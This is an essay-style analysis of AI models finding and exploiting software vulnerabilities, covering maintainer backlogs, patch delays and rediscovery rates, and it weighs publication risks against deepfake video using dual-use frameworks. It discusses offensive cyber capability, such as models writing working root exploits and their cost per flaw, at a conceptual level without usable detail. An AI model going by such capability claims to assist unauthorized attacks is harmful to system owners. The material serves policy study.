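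Anthropic reported in May that about 50 partner organisations had found more than ten thousand severe vulnerabilities, mostly in their own software. Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs and considered 400 of them severe. Its team judged that the model raised false alarms less often than human testers. Companies using a separate Anthropic tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

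These companies can fix their own code and pay people to do it. Reports about open-source software often go to volunteers, who have to understand a stranger's claim and write a patch in their spare time. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 severe flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). Several maintainers told the company they couldn't keep up, and some asked it to slow down.

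### The volunteers' backlog

The gap had widened by November. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports Garrity's breakdown of the ledger as of 2 November.

| Status | Number |
|---|---|
| All suspected flaws found | 37,966 |
| Listed in the ledger | 7,349 |
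| Listed, but a duplicate | 1,654 |
| Listed, but withdrawn | 419 |
| Listed, not yet reported to the maintainer | 193 |
| Reported, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Maintainers had fixed 217 of 5,083 reported flaws, or about 4%, and only 15 of those since 8 September. At that pace, fixing the other 4,866 would take almost 49 years.

The real state of repair is surely better than the ledger shows. Garrity found 442 CVE numbers credited to Anthropic, more than twice the number of fixes in the ledger, which Anthropic updates only occasionally and in bulk. Anthropic also says that some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it. More than half of the entries are new since early September, so many maintainers may still be within the usual 90 days. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger leaves out everything that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco patch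 in their own products. The ledger is good evidence of a backlog in open-source software, but it doesn't measure the whole project's repairs.

Anthropic also has too few people to check the flaws it suspects. In October it had more than 29,000 suspected flaws and had checked only about 6,000 by hand. It began offering maintainers a scanner to run themselves, and it sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to those who had asked to receive everything. This shifts the checking from a company with a large budget to maintainers, who are often unpaid.

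The burden that automated reports place on maintainers depends on how many are correct. By May, Anthropic and six outside firms had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated as severe. They confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as severe. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, accepted only one of the first five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from Mythos. By November he had 45 more reports from Anthropic and had reviewed 34. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and left nine undecided. If each check took half a day, the 19 rejected reports would have taken nearly two working weeks.

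Both sets of figures could be accurate. Many experts had already examined curl, so it probably had fewer serious flaws left than most projects, and false alarms would then make up a larger share of the reports. The two sides may also count differently, because a bug can be real without being useful to an attacker, and maintainers usually know better than outsiders which inputs an attacker can control.

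OpenAI's programme for open-source projects checks findings before sending them to maintainers. Engineers from Trail of Bits reproduce each finding, remove duplicates and reassess the severity. They also help write the patches. OpenAI reports that by June they had found hundreds of security issues in 19 projects and got dozens of patches accepted. A similar effort at Red Hat, a company that sells Linux to businesses, had fixed 400 open-source vulnerabilities by October, according to Poireault (2026), in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. Such programmes clearly help, but these numbers are small compared with a backlog of thousands.

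The Linux kernel has many paid developers, but in September 2026 its maintainers described themselves as "completely overwhelmed" as the kernel approached 2,000 recorded vulnerabilities per release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. Many of these flaws are minor, because the kernel team gives a CVE number to almost any fix that might affect security. But the team applies that policy every year, so it probably doesn't explain the steep rise in a graph by the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, which TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) describes.

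Two months later, there were signs of improvement. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said that AI fixes had driven most of the progress in the latest kernel. In BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs inside it, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. A bug report with a good patch takes much less work than one without, though a person still has to review it. If models become as useful for fixing bugs as they are for finding them, the backlog could be temporary.

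### Machines that stay unpatched

Even a finished patch may not reach the people who need it. Moody's, a credit rating firm, found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch (*Infosecurity Magazine*, October 2026). A hospital or factory may have good reason to delay, because an update can disrupt equipment that has to run all day, so staff need to test it first.

Some devices never get the update. A library such as wolfSSL is built into products from many manufacturers. When its maintainers release a patch, each manufacturer has to include it in new software for each model, and the owner then has to install that software. The manufacturer may have gone out of business or stopped supporting the model, and the owner of a home router or security camera may not know it needs updating.

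The FBI warned in May 2025 that criminals were taking over routers that manufacturers no longer supported and using them to hide the source of other crimes. When a researcher publishes a flaw in such a router, its owner can replace or disconnect it, but most owners will never hear about the flaw. Attackers can keep exploiting the flaw for as long as the router is plugged in. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to provide security updates, generally for at least five years, but its main requirements don't apply until December 2027 and won't help with most devices already in people's homes.

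Defenders can make unpatched systems harder to attack by turning off unused features and adding general protections. In OpenAI's search of Linux, agents gained root through 948 flaws on a common version, but only 21 of their exploits worked on the hardened system that Google uses for its kernelCTF hacking contest, according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026). Hardening therefore seems to have blocked about 98% of the attacks without any patches. Still, OpenAI's search produced nearly as many successful attacks on that system as people had managed in all of 2026, which was 26.

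### Do vulnerabilities run out?

If a program contains 100 flaws and attackers discover ten of them at random each year, fixing 50 cuts their discoveries in half. If it contains 100,000, fixing 50 makes almost no difference, because attackers will find others. Eric Rescorla raised this problem in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), when most security researchers assumed that finding flaws was useful.

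His argument compares two outcomes. If a defender finds a flaw and publishes a patch, attackers learn about it and harm people who are slow to update. Call that harm U. If the defender leaves the flaw alone, an attacker may find it anyway, with probability p. The attacker then does some harm in secret, S, before anyone notices, after which the maker publishes a patch and the harm U follows as well. Finding and patching the flaw is better if

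p·(S + U) > U, or p > U ÷ (S + U)

If secret attacks and attacks on slow updaters would do equal harm, patching is worthwhile only when p is above 50%. That threshold falls to 20% if most users update within days and U is a quarter of S, and rises to 80% if many users never update and U is four times S. The same search could therefore protect people who use a browser that updates itself but harm people with old routers.

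Rescorla studied published flaws in several operating systems and found no clear sign that discoveries slowed as the products aged. He concluded that the supply of flaws might be so large that finding them did little good. Later evidence was more encouraging. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD and found that people reported flaws in the original code less and less often, as we would expect if those flaws were running out.

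The argument also overstates the usual danger of publication. It treats U as a certain harm, but attackers exploit only about one in a hundred published flaws, so the average U is small. But the same low rate weakens the case for patching, because attackers would probably have ignored most of those flaws even if they had found them first.

It is still unclear whether software has few enough vulnerabilities for defenders to find them all. GPT-6 Cyber helped find severe vulnerabilities in Firefox even after Mozilla had fixed others with the help of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's October search of Linux found far more exploitable flaws than its July search, even allowing for the larger budget. Stronger models can evidently find flaws that earlier ones missed, so when a search stops finding flaws, there may still be some that the model can't detect. Programmers also keep adding flaws, but AI can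 check new code immediately. OpenAI reports finding three exploitable flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that Google fixed within days of their introduction.

### How often people find the same flaw

Fixing flaws can protect people even if the supply of flaws is enormous. The benefit depends on p, the chance that an attacker would have found the same flaw the defender fixed. If attackers and defenders use similar tools, both will tend to find the easiest flaws first, so each fix is more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker already has or would soon have found. If they rarely find the same flaws, most fixes protect nobody from a secret attack but still reveal a flaw that attackers can use against people who are slow to update.

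Two studies from 2017 tried to measure this overlap. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group held. The underlying flaws stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years. In a typical collection, other people would find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 reported vulnerabilities in widely used software such as Chrome and Android, and estimated that at least two people independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year.

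The difference probably comes from what each study counted. People who keep exploits for years tend to choose flaws that others are unlikely to find, whereas many researchers compete for bounties on browser and phone bugs. Neither study could measure how often criminals and spies found the same flaws without disclosing them, so the true rates may be higher.

Overlap seems to have grown with AI. The Register's *Dirty Frag, Copy Fail, Fragnesia* quotes Christopher Robinson, chief security architect at the Open Source Security Foundation, as saying that roughly 30% of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates, which he blames on AI. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that about a third of the flaws from OpenAI's Linux search were already under public discussion. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600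 in two months, and VulnCheck argues that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. These figures are all high, though none measures quite the same thing as the 2017 studies.

Overlap also gives a rough way to estimate how many flaws remain, which biologists use to count fish in a lake. If one team finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

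N ≈ n₁·n₂ ÷ m

If the teams find 300 and 200 flaws with 100 in common, the estimated total is 600. If they have only 10 in common, it is 6,000. Applied to OpenAI's search, the method suggests that other people had already found about a third of the flaws that such a search could find. However, the method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Teams with similar models tend to find the same easy ones, so it underestimates how many flaws remain.

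The hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin illustrates how defenders benefit when they find the same flaws as attackers. OpenAI found a Firefox flaw with GPT-5.5 during its own safety tests, and Mozilla patched it two days before the contest. Five of the six registered Firefox entries then withdrew, and nobody demonstrated a working attack on the browser. OpenAI says the patch prompted the withdrawals. If so, several teams had probably prepared attacks that relied on that flaw, and one patch stopped them all. If the flaws criminals hold overlap to a similar degree with those defenders find, automated searches could disable many exploits that defenders didn't know existed.

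But frequent rediscovery also makes it harder for defenders to keep a flaw secret while they prepare a patch. In late April 2026, researchers revealed a serious Linux flaw called Copy Fail, which they had found after running an AI tool on the kernel for "about an hour", according to The Stack's *Linux bug "Copy Fail"*. Soon afterwards, Hyunwoo Kim privately reported another flaw, Dirty Frag, and the Linux security team agreed to keep it secret until 12 May. An unrelated third party made it public on 7 May, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*. Kim then released the details too, before all the patches were ready.

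## What sets these two apart from other AI research that could be misused?

Criminals can misuse many kinds of AI research, so anyone who wants special limits on video generation and automated vulnerability detection needs to explain how these two differ from the rest. Hagendorff gives five factors for comparing such research, adapted from frameworks for other dual-use technologies: the size of the possible harm, how soon it could happen, how easily people can get the knowledge, how much skill they need, and how aware others are that the knowledge exists or that someone is misusing it.

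### Reading the five factors

Hagendorff describes a "low" and a "high" case for each factor, but "high" doesn't always mean more risk. It does for size of harm, where the high case includes casualties and damage to whole societies, and for imminence, where people already have the knowledge or soon will. For skill, "high" means that only experts can get the knowledge, which keeps most criminals out. The row for ease of access appears to be reversed in the preprint, because its "high" case describes classified knowledge and hard-to-get equipment. It makes sense if read as difficulty of access. Someone who counted the "high" ratings could therefore rank a secret system that only experts can run as riskier than an app that anyone can download.

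Awareness of possible misuse can reduce or increase the risk of harm. People can respond to misuse that is easy to see, but publicity that alerts them can also inform malicious actors. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019) that these actors' awareness affects how likely a capability is to cause harm.

The size of harm is also hard to rate, because Hagendorff's low category covers both minor harm and harm to single individuals, and a sexual deepfake can severely harm one person.

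Hagendorff adds questions from the law professor Rebecca Crootof, such as whether the harm is permanent, whether anyone can trace its source and whether the victim can get redress. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, also asks whether victims are likely to learn of the injury and what benefits people would lose if the research stayed unpublished, but Hagendorff omits these two questions. The question about lost benefits is especially important for vulnerability finding, because defenders need the same tools to fix their software.

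### Five fields compared

In the table, a high rating on any of the five factors means more risk. The ratings are rough judgements for late 2026.

| Field | Size of harm | Imminence | Ease of access | Ease of use | Ease of hiding misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic video | Medium: a clip can devastate a person but usually targets only one. | High: abusers and fraudsters already use it. | High: anyone can download a capable model. | High: a photo and a sentence can be enough. | Medium: people notice public fakes, but many clips circulate privately. |
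| Vulnerability finding | High: one flaw can expose millions of machines. | High: criminals have already used AI to write an exploit. | Medium: developers restrict their strongest models but not weaker ones. | Medium: untrained people have obtained exploits, but with a restricted model. | High: a careful intruder can stay hidden for years. |
| Text generation | Medium: a campaign can reach millions, but most messages change little. | High: criminals already use it for phishing. | High: many capable models are free. | High: the user only has to ask. | High: readers often can't tell what wrote a message. |
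| Inferring private traits from photographs | Medium: exposure can endanger people where others punish the trait. | Medium: researchers have demonstrated it in tests. | High: it needs only photographs and ordinary software. | Medium: someone has to collect labelled photos and train a classifier. | High: the person in the photo sees nothing happen. |
| Biological design | High: a pathogen could kill a great many people. | Low: the first virus with an AI-generated genome infects only bacteria. | Medium: many tools are public, but a weapon also needs materials. | Low: the user needs laboratory skills as well as software. | Medium: preparations can stay secret, but an outbreak can't. |

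A single risk rating for automated vulnerability detection can cover very different outcomes, from harm that has already begun to a catastrophe that may never happen. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, describes automated vulnerability discovery as already under way, but lists models capable of autonomous cyber operations among the low-probability, high-impact risks.

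Text generation and synthetic video get almost the same ratings, yet they do different kinds of harm. A false article can damage a woman's reputation, but a synthetic video can show her colleagues what looks like her naked body. Large text campaigns may still depend on human organisers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a version without safeguards was well below the capability needed to run an influence campaign by itself. Two months later, a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better, according to that model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), so this limit may not last.

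Research on predicting private traits is unusual because a single paper can create much of the danger. In 2018 Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang reported that a neural network could detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces. John Leuner later confirmed some of their findings, although it is unclear how much the network relied on grooming and presentation rather than facial features. Kosinski and Wang argued that withholding the work could deprive people of the chance to protect themselves. Leuner withheld the source of his data to reduce the threat. Even an inaccurate classifier can be dangerous, because a government that believes its predictions may act on them.

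Biological design could do the most damage, but someone has to turn the design into a living thing. That requires physical DNA, and companies that make it can screen orders first. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, which found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how accessible it was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that chat interfaces now let non-experts operate some of these tools, though the effect on overall risk is unclear. The low rating for imminence could change soon, since Anthropic thinks its restricted model Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if they had it without safeguards.

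People can use a deepfake or an exploit without manufacturing anything. Hagendorff notes that digital goods can be copied at almost no cost and sent with few traces, which makes export controls and reporting rules very difficult to enforce. Text generators are just as easy to copy, and criminals already use them too, so what distinguishes video generation and vulnerability detection is how each attack works and what its victims can repair.

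### Deceiving people and breaking into machines

The harm a deepfake does depends on how people react to it. Fraud works only if the victim believes the video, while a sexual deepfake can do harm even when viewers know it is fake. A fraudster can't be sure the video will work. The employee at Arup, for example, might have hung up and phoned the real finance chief.

Machines with the same software and settings usually react to an exploit in the same way, so an attacker can test it privately until it works, then use it on many other machines. However, Carlini and colleagues expect that compiling the Linux kernel with different settings would break the particular exploits they describe. Still, a fraudster has no exact copy of the victim to practice on.

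The cost of each extra victim is therefore very different. OpenAI's Linux search cost about $1,280 per exploitable flaw. If an attacker could use one such flaw on a million machines, the search would cost about a tenth of a cent per machine:

$1,280 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $0.0013

Someone who wanted to make deepfakes of a million different people would need a million clips, which would cost 15 million yuan even at MAGI-2's price of 15 yuan for 30 seconds. The comparison overstates what an attacker can do with the exploit, because those Linux flaws are useful only to someone who already has some access to each machine. There are also exceptions, since a fake video of a disaster can mislead a whole city, and a spy may use a zero-day against a single journalist's phone.

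Victims also differ in what they can repair. A company can patch the flaw, restore its files from a backup and change its passwords, though it can't take back medical records that the intruder copied. A woman in a sexual deepfake can't make people forget the clip. Both can struggle to trace the culprit, because an intruder can attack through other people's routers, and a forger can run a downloaded model at home and post from an anonymous account.

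### Dangerous skills as by-products

A model that gets better at writing code also tends to get better at breaking it, because both tasks require understanding how a program can fail. Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, for example, but the model learned to do so through general improvements. Carlini and colleagues write that these same improvements also made it much better at patching vulnerabilities. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it one evening to find flaws that would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, and by morning it had produced a complete, working exploit.

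In 2019, Hagendorff expected this kind of "deskilling", in which people need less and less expertise to misuse machine learning. He was thinking of ready-made software and how-to manuals, but with Mythos Preview, the model itself supplied the expertise.

Even if Anthropic's account is right, the model could still have learned something about attacks. When Carlini and colleagues asked it to exploit known Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to walkthroughs that others had published. A developer might therefore weaken the skill by removing such material from the training data, but the model's general understanding of code would remain.

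Anthropic has tried to separate the dangerous skill from the useful one. While training Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, it experimented with reducing the model's cyber capabilities specifically. Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview at security work, but it was also less capable in general, so we can't tell how much the experiment achieved.

Anthropic did not train Opus 5, released in July, specifically for security tasks, yet it improved at them. Quartz (2026) reports that the model found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time in one of Anthropic's tests, almost level with Mythos 5 at 80%. But it produced working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. The exploit counts are small, but the results suggest that a model can become very good at finding flaws while remaining much worse at exploiting them.

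Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a similar split. Its researchers combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months (plausibly 3 to 13) ahead of the previous trend. They were less sure that it was a large advance in finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at that and the surge in reported vulnerabilities could have come from companies spending more on searches.

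If developers could release a model's ability to find vulnerabilities without its ability to exploit them, defenders would get much of the benefit, and attackers would still have to develop the exploits. But the gap between Anthropic's general and restricted models soon narrowed. In September, Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test that Anthropic reported. It isn't clear whether general improvements alone explain this. Cheaper models are following. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved*, reports that the mid-range Sonnet 5.5 beat the company's flagship on a coding test. Sonnet 5.5 was also the first Sonnet model to need cyber safeguards.

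Film-makers and forgers both want a video model that keeps a character's face the same from shot to shot and matches the lips to the words. Developers can filter sexual material out of the training data, as Alibaba did, but filtering out faces would leave the model of little use to a film studio. Training also can't teach a model to determine whether the person in a photograph has agreed to appear in a video. Similarly, a model that finds software vulnerabilities can't easily determine from a program's code whether the user has permission to attack the computer that runs it.

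### What could a publication limit cover?

It is hard to name a paper that someone should have withheld. Hagendorff contrasts single inventions, such as a program that wins at poker, with deepfakes, which emerged from many small advances. Two of the techniques behind current video models, attention and low-rank adaptation, came from research on language. AddressSanitizer, which lets an AI agent check its guesses about memory faults, is a debugging tool. A reviewer who judged any of this work on its own would have had little reason to stop it, and stopping it would have held back much harmless research.

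Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest assessing risks at the start of a project, but they acknowledge that this is difficult for very general capabilities. Hagendorff calls efforts to restrict foundational research "misleading" for much the same reason. He would consider limits only on very specific applied research, for instance in synthetic media, and he concedes that even these would undermine scientific freedom.

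A limit can apply to a trained model instead of a paper. Even if all the ideas are public, a developer has to pay to combine them in a model, and can then decide who uses it and for what. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is open to the public, but its safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted and went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards affect fewer than 5% of sessions on average, though they sometimes catch harmless requests.

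A developer can also limit particular tasks. Anthropic lets all users of Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks searches of compiled programs, which it considers more common in attacks. This is a sensible way to let companies check their own private code, but it does less to protect open-source software such as Linux, because attackers can read that source code too.

Publication limits stop working once someone else publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Epoch AI reports a claim by the start-up AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. Recognising vulnerabilities is easier than finding them unaided in a large program, and it doesn't show that those models can write exploits. Open video models already come close to the best closed ones and sometimes fool viewers more often. Restricting a company's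 video model therefore does little to hinder forgers, but restricting its best exploit-writing model may still deny attackers something they can't easily get elsewhere.

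## When does publishing help defenders more than attackers?

A bug-finding method works for criminals as well as for software makers, so whether to publish it depends on which side gains more. Shevlane and Dafoe set out a framework for judging this by applying the offense-defense balance to knowledge. Scholars of international relations use that concept to ask whether a weapon such as the machine gun makes attacking easier than defending. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research with a risk of misuse would make people less safe in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

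### What attackers gain

Publication helps attackers little if they would have had the knowledge anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. Attackers might discover the knowledge themselves or learn it from one another, for example on a criminal forum where one skilled member can share techniques with the rest.

How much publishing helps attackers also depends on whether they can apply what they read. An attacker with a working exploit may need only a target, but most fraudsters can't use a paper on a better way to train video models until somebody builds an app from it. Defensive research can help attackers too. For example, a forger can train a generator to fool a published deepfake detector.

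The people who gain most from a publication are those who can use the work but could not have produced it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". An intelligence agency with its own AI researchers could manage without the paper, and someone who struggles to install software can't do much with it. A competent programmer with no research training may gain a great deal.

Publishing helps people who can use a release but couldn't easily have produced it themselves, and the size of that group depends on what the researcher releases. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had an idea, publishing it benefits nearly everyone able to use it. Releasing an exploit that runs at the press of a button helps even "script kiddies", people who run attack tools without understanding them. A scientific insight mostly helps experts who had almost reached it, code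 helps less skilled people, and trained weights help those who can't afford the training. The two Brown students who rebuilt GPT-2 were among the most capable people who could still benefit from that model's weights, since they could train their own version for about $50,000.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication can make a difference even if a hostile state could do the work itself, because not all attackers are that capable. Most people who make sexual deepfakes, for example, have no research laboratory.

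### What defenders gain

Defenders may also have the knowledge already. Large technology companies employ many AI researchers, so Shevlane and Dafoe expect that these companies would often be the most likely to discover a relevant insight independently. Publishing it would then give attackers new knowledge but add little for defenders, who would soon have found it themselves.

Publication can also warn defenders about a danger. A warning is most valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses, because nobody can repair a flaw they don't know about. It is much less valuable when the misuse is already obvious, as with people using image and video models to make sexual deepfakes.

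After a warning about a vulnerability, someone has to fix it. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a 2026 pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Defenders can also be slower to adopt new tools than attackers, who don't have to meet the same reliability requirements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI tools lack standard quality checks, which makes them hard to adopt in critical sectors where reliability is essential.

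Effort to find a defence helps only if one exists. A small change sometimes removes the weakness, but the weakness may also be part of what makes the system useful. Detecting an attack may be enough to stop it, but some attacks may be too powerful for any defence.

Finally, the solution has to reach the people at risk. A company can fix its website once for all its visitors, but replacing a physical device or changing how people behave takes much longer.

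### Pathogens, master keys and centrifuges

Most of these factors favor publishing software flaws, because patches are often quick to write and easy to distribute, and attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaws themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe compare software security with fields where publication protects people less.

Research on how to make a dangerous virus can help defenders if it leads to a vaccine or treatment. But scientists still have no vaccine for HIV, despite decades of work. If a new virus were equally hard to vaccinate against, publishing instructions for making it would help attackers but do little to help doctors.

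In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed how someone with an ordinary key to one door could work out the master key for the whole building. Fixing the flaw meant giving up master keys, which are useful, and changing locks building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Blaze came from computer security, where people usually see disclosure as a public service. Shevlane and Dafoe use the dispute to warn against applying one field's habits to another.

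Nuclear research is the most extreme of their examples. If scientists had published detailed work on uranium enrichment in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have been better able to destroy each other's cities. A centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a better bunker, so sharing the knowledge with both sides would still have favoured attack.

Voice and video fraud seems closest to the master key case. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss criminals who faked a chief executive's voice by phone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice. People can't simply stop relying on voices, although a company can require a second check before it sends money. Sexual deepfakes are more like the centrifuge case, because knowing how the generator works does very little to protect the woman in the clip.

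### Are software flaws still easier to repair?

Shevlane and Dafoe argue for caution about AI research mainly because people can repair software more easily than social habits. Evidence from 2026 supports the comparison, but it also shows that software repair can be slow.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence on large companies. It compares 13 American organisations that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms excluded. The American group's vulnerability disclosures more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms'. The American organisations still fixed flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers, at least about as fast as before, which suggests that repair was not the bottleneck. The estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.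 Linux distributors kept their median time to a fix at one day. Before, attackers exploited 1.4% of the American group's flaws within a month, and this share fell by about 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms.

However, Mosk could measure repair only for flaws that someone had fixed and disclosed. Mosk's estimates imply roughly 470 extra disclosures a month, far fewer than the 10,000 severe flaws that Anthropic's partners had reported finding, so a large backlog may be missing from the data. The data also can't show when users installed the patches. These organisations are also rich, unlike the volunteers struggling with thousands of AI-generated reports.

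AI also threatens the timing that makes disclosure safe. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions under which coordinated disclosure works: attackers must not already know the flaw, the maker must patch it before someone else finds it, and turning the patch into an exploit must take longer than installing it. Landolt and colleagues argue that AI weakens all three. They cite evidence that the time from patch to exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours, while they use an average repair time of about 63 days. VulnCheck's steady count of early attacks suggests that criminals had not made much use of this gap by mid-2026.

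For deepfakes, the usual proposal is to warn people. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested how well this works. In one experiment, 275 Americans watched a one-minute video in which a fictional official seemed to admit taking a bribe, then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

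| Video | Warning | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake confession | None | 2.14 |
| Deepfake confession | "Deepfakes exist" | 0.73 |
| Deepfake confession | "This video is a deepfake" | 0.62 |
| Real confession | None | 2.18 |
| Real confession | "Deepfakes exist" | 1.49 |
| Confession drowned out by noise | None | −0.29 |

Compared with the video that hid the confession, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific warning. More than a third of the effect therefore remained even when every viewer had received the warning. Across the experiments, the deepfake influenced even people who said they believed the warning. The general warning also made viewers doubt the real confession, which could increase the liar's dividend.

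These results may overstate the problem, because the official was fictional and some participants may have answered as if they were following a story. Still, other attempts to strengthen warnings have had little success. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* tested videos in which a witness accuses someone of a crime, and found that giving viewers further reasons to distrust the witness didn't make the warning more effective.

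### One flaw, a method or a model

The security argument for openness that Shevlane and Dafoe describe concerns individual vulnerabilities, each of which a patch can close.

No single patch can protect against a bug-finding method, so defenders would have to use the method themselves and fix the bugs it finds before attackers get to them. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that researchers who publish AI agents for penetration testing (attacking a system to test its security) mainly want to prepare defenders, and that they often describe their prototypes as too weak for real criminals to use.

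That second justification can soon stop applying. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to judge a paper by the methods likely to follow from it, not by the weaknesses of the first version. Some people dismissed the danger of GPT-2 because its text was hard to steer, but other researchers soon began to solve that problem. A bug-finding method can improve even if nobody changes it, because the user can switch to a better language model, as OpenAI did between its two searches of Linux.

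Releasing a capable model goes further, since it gives both sides a supply of new flaws. Landolt and colleagues built a mathematical game to study this. In each week of the game, a player attempts one step and succeeds with a certain probability. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and release it, whereas an attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average, so

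expected time = 1/κ₁ + 1/κ₂ + …

For Mythos Preview, they put the weekly chances at 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. Releasing the patch takes another week. The attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks on average, and the defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks. The rest of the table uses the same calculation with their figures for the older Claude Opus 4.6.

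| Who has the newer model | Attacker's exploit is ready after | Defender's patch is out after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model makes the defender faster but doubles the attacker's lead, from about one and a half weeks to three. If only the defender has it, the patch comes out first, though users still need time to install it. In the full game, where attackers can also reverse-engineer patches, Landolt and colleagues found that as the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became about a quarter more frequent and defenders were hardly better off.

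The weekly probabilities are weak evidence because GPT-5.1 estimated them from benchmark results while playing five imaginary experts. The game also covers at most three flaws at once and assumes the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. But the main result depends less on the exact probabilities than on the fact that the defender has more steps to complete than the attacker.

A laboratory can also share a model's findings without sharing the model. In August 2026 Anthropic began using Mythos 5 to scan enterprise customers' code, giving them the results but no direct access to the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

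### A worked example

A simple formula can show how Shevlane and Dafoe's factors combine. It isn't theirs, and all the inputs below are invented for illustration:

Change in harm = (1 − pA)·a·L − (1 − pD)·s·d·L

L is the harm at stake. The first part is the harm publication adds by giving attackers something they would otherwise lack, and the second is the harm it prevents by helping defenders. A negative result means publication makes people safer.

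| Input | Meaning | Bug finder | Likeness generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| pA | Chance that attackers have the knowledge anyway | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| a | Chance that attackers can apply it | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| pD | Chance that defenders have it anyway | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| s | Chance that a fix exists | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| d | Share of targets that the fix reaches | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The likeness generator is a tool that makes video of a chosen person. The results are:

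- Bug finder: 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.20 − 0.44 = −0.24, so harm falls by 0.24L.
- Likeness generator: 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.63 − 0.045 ≈ +0.59, so harm rises by 0.59L.

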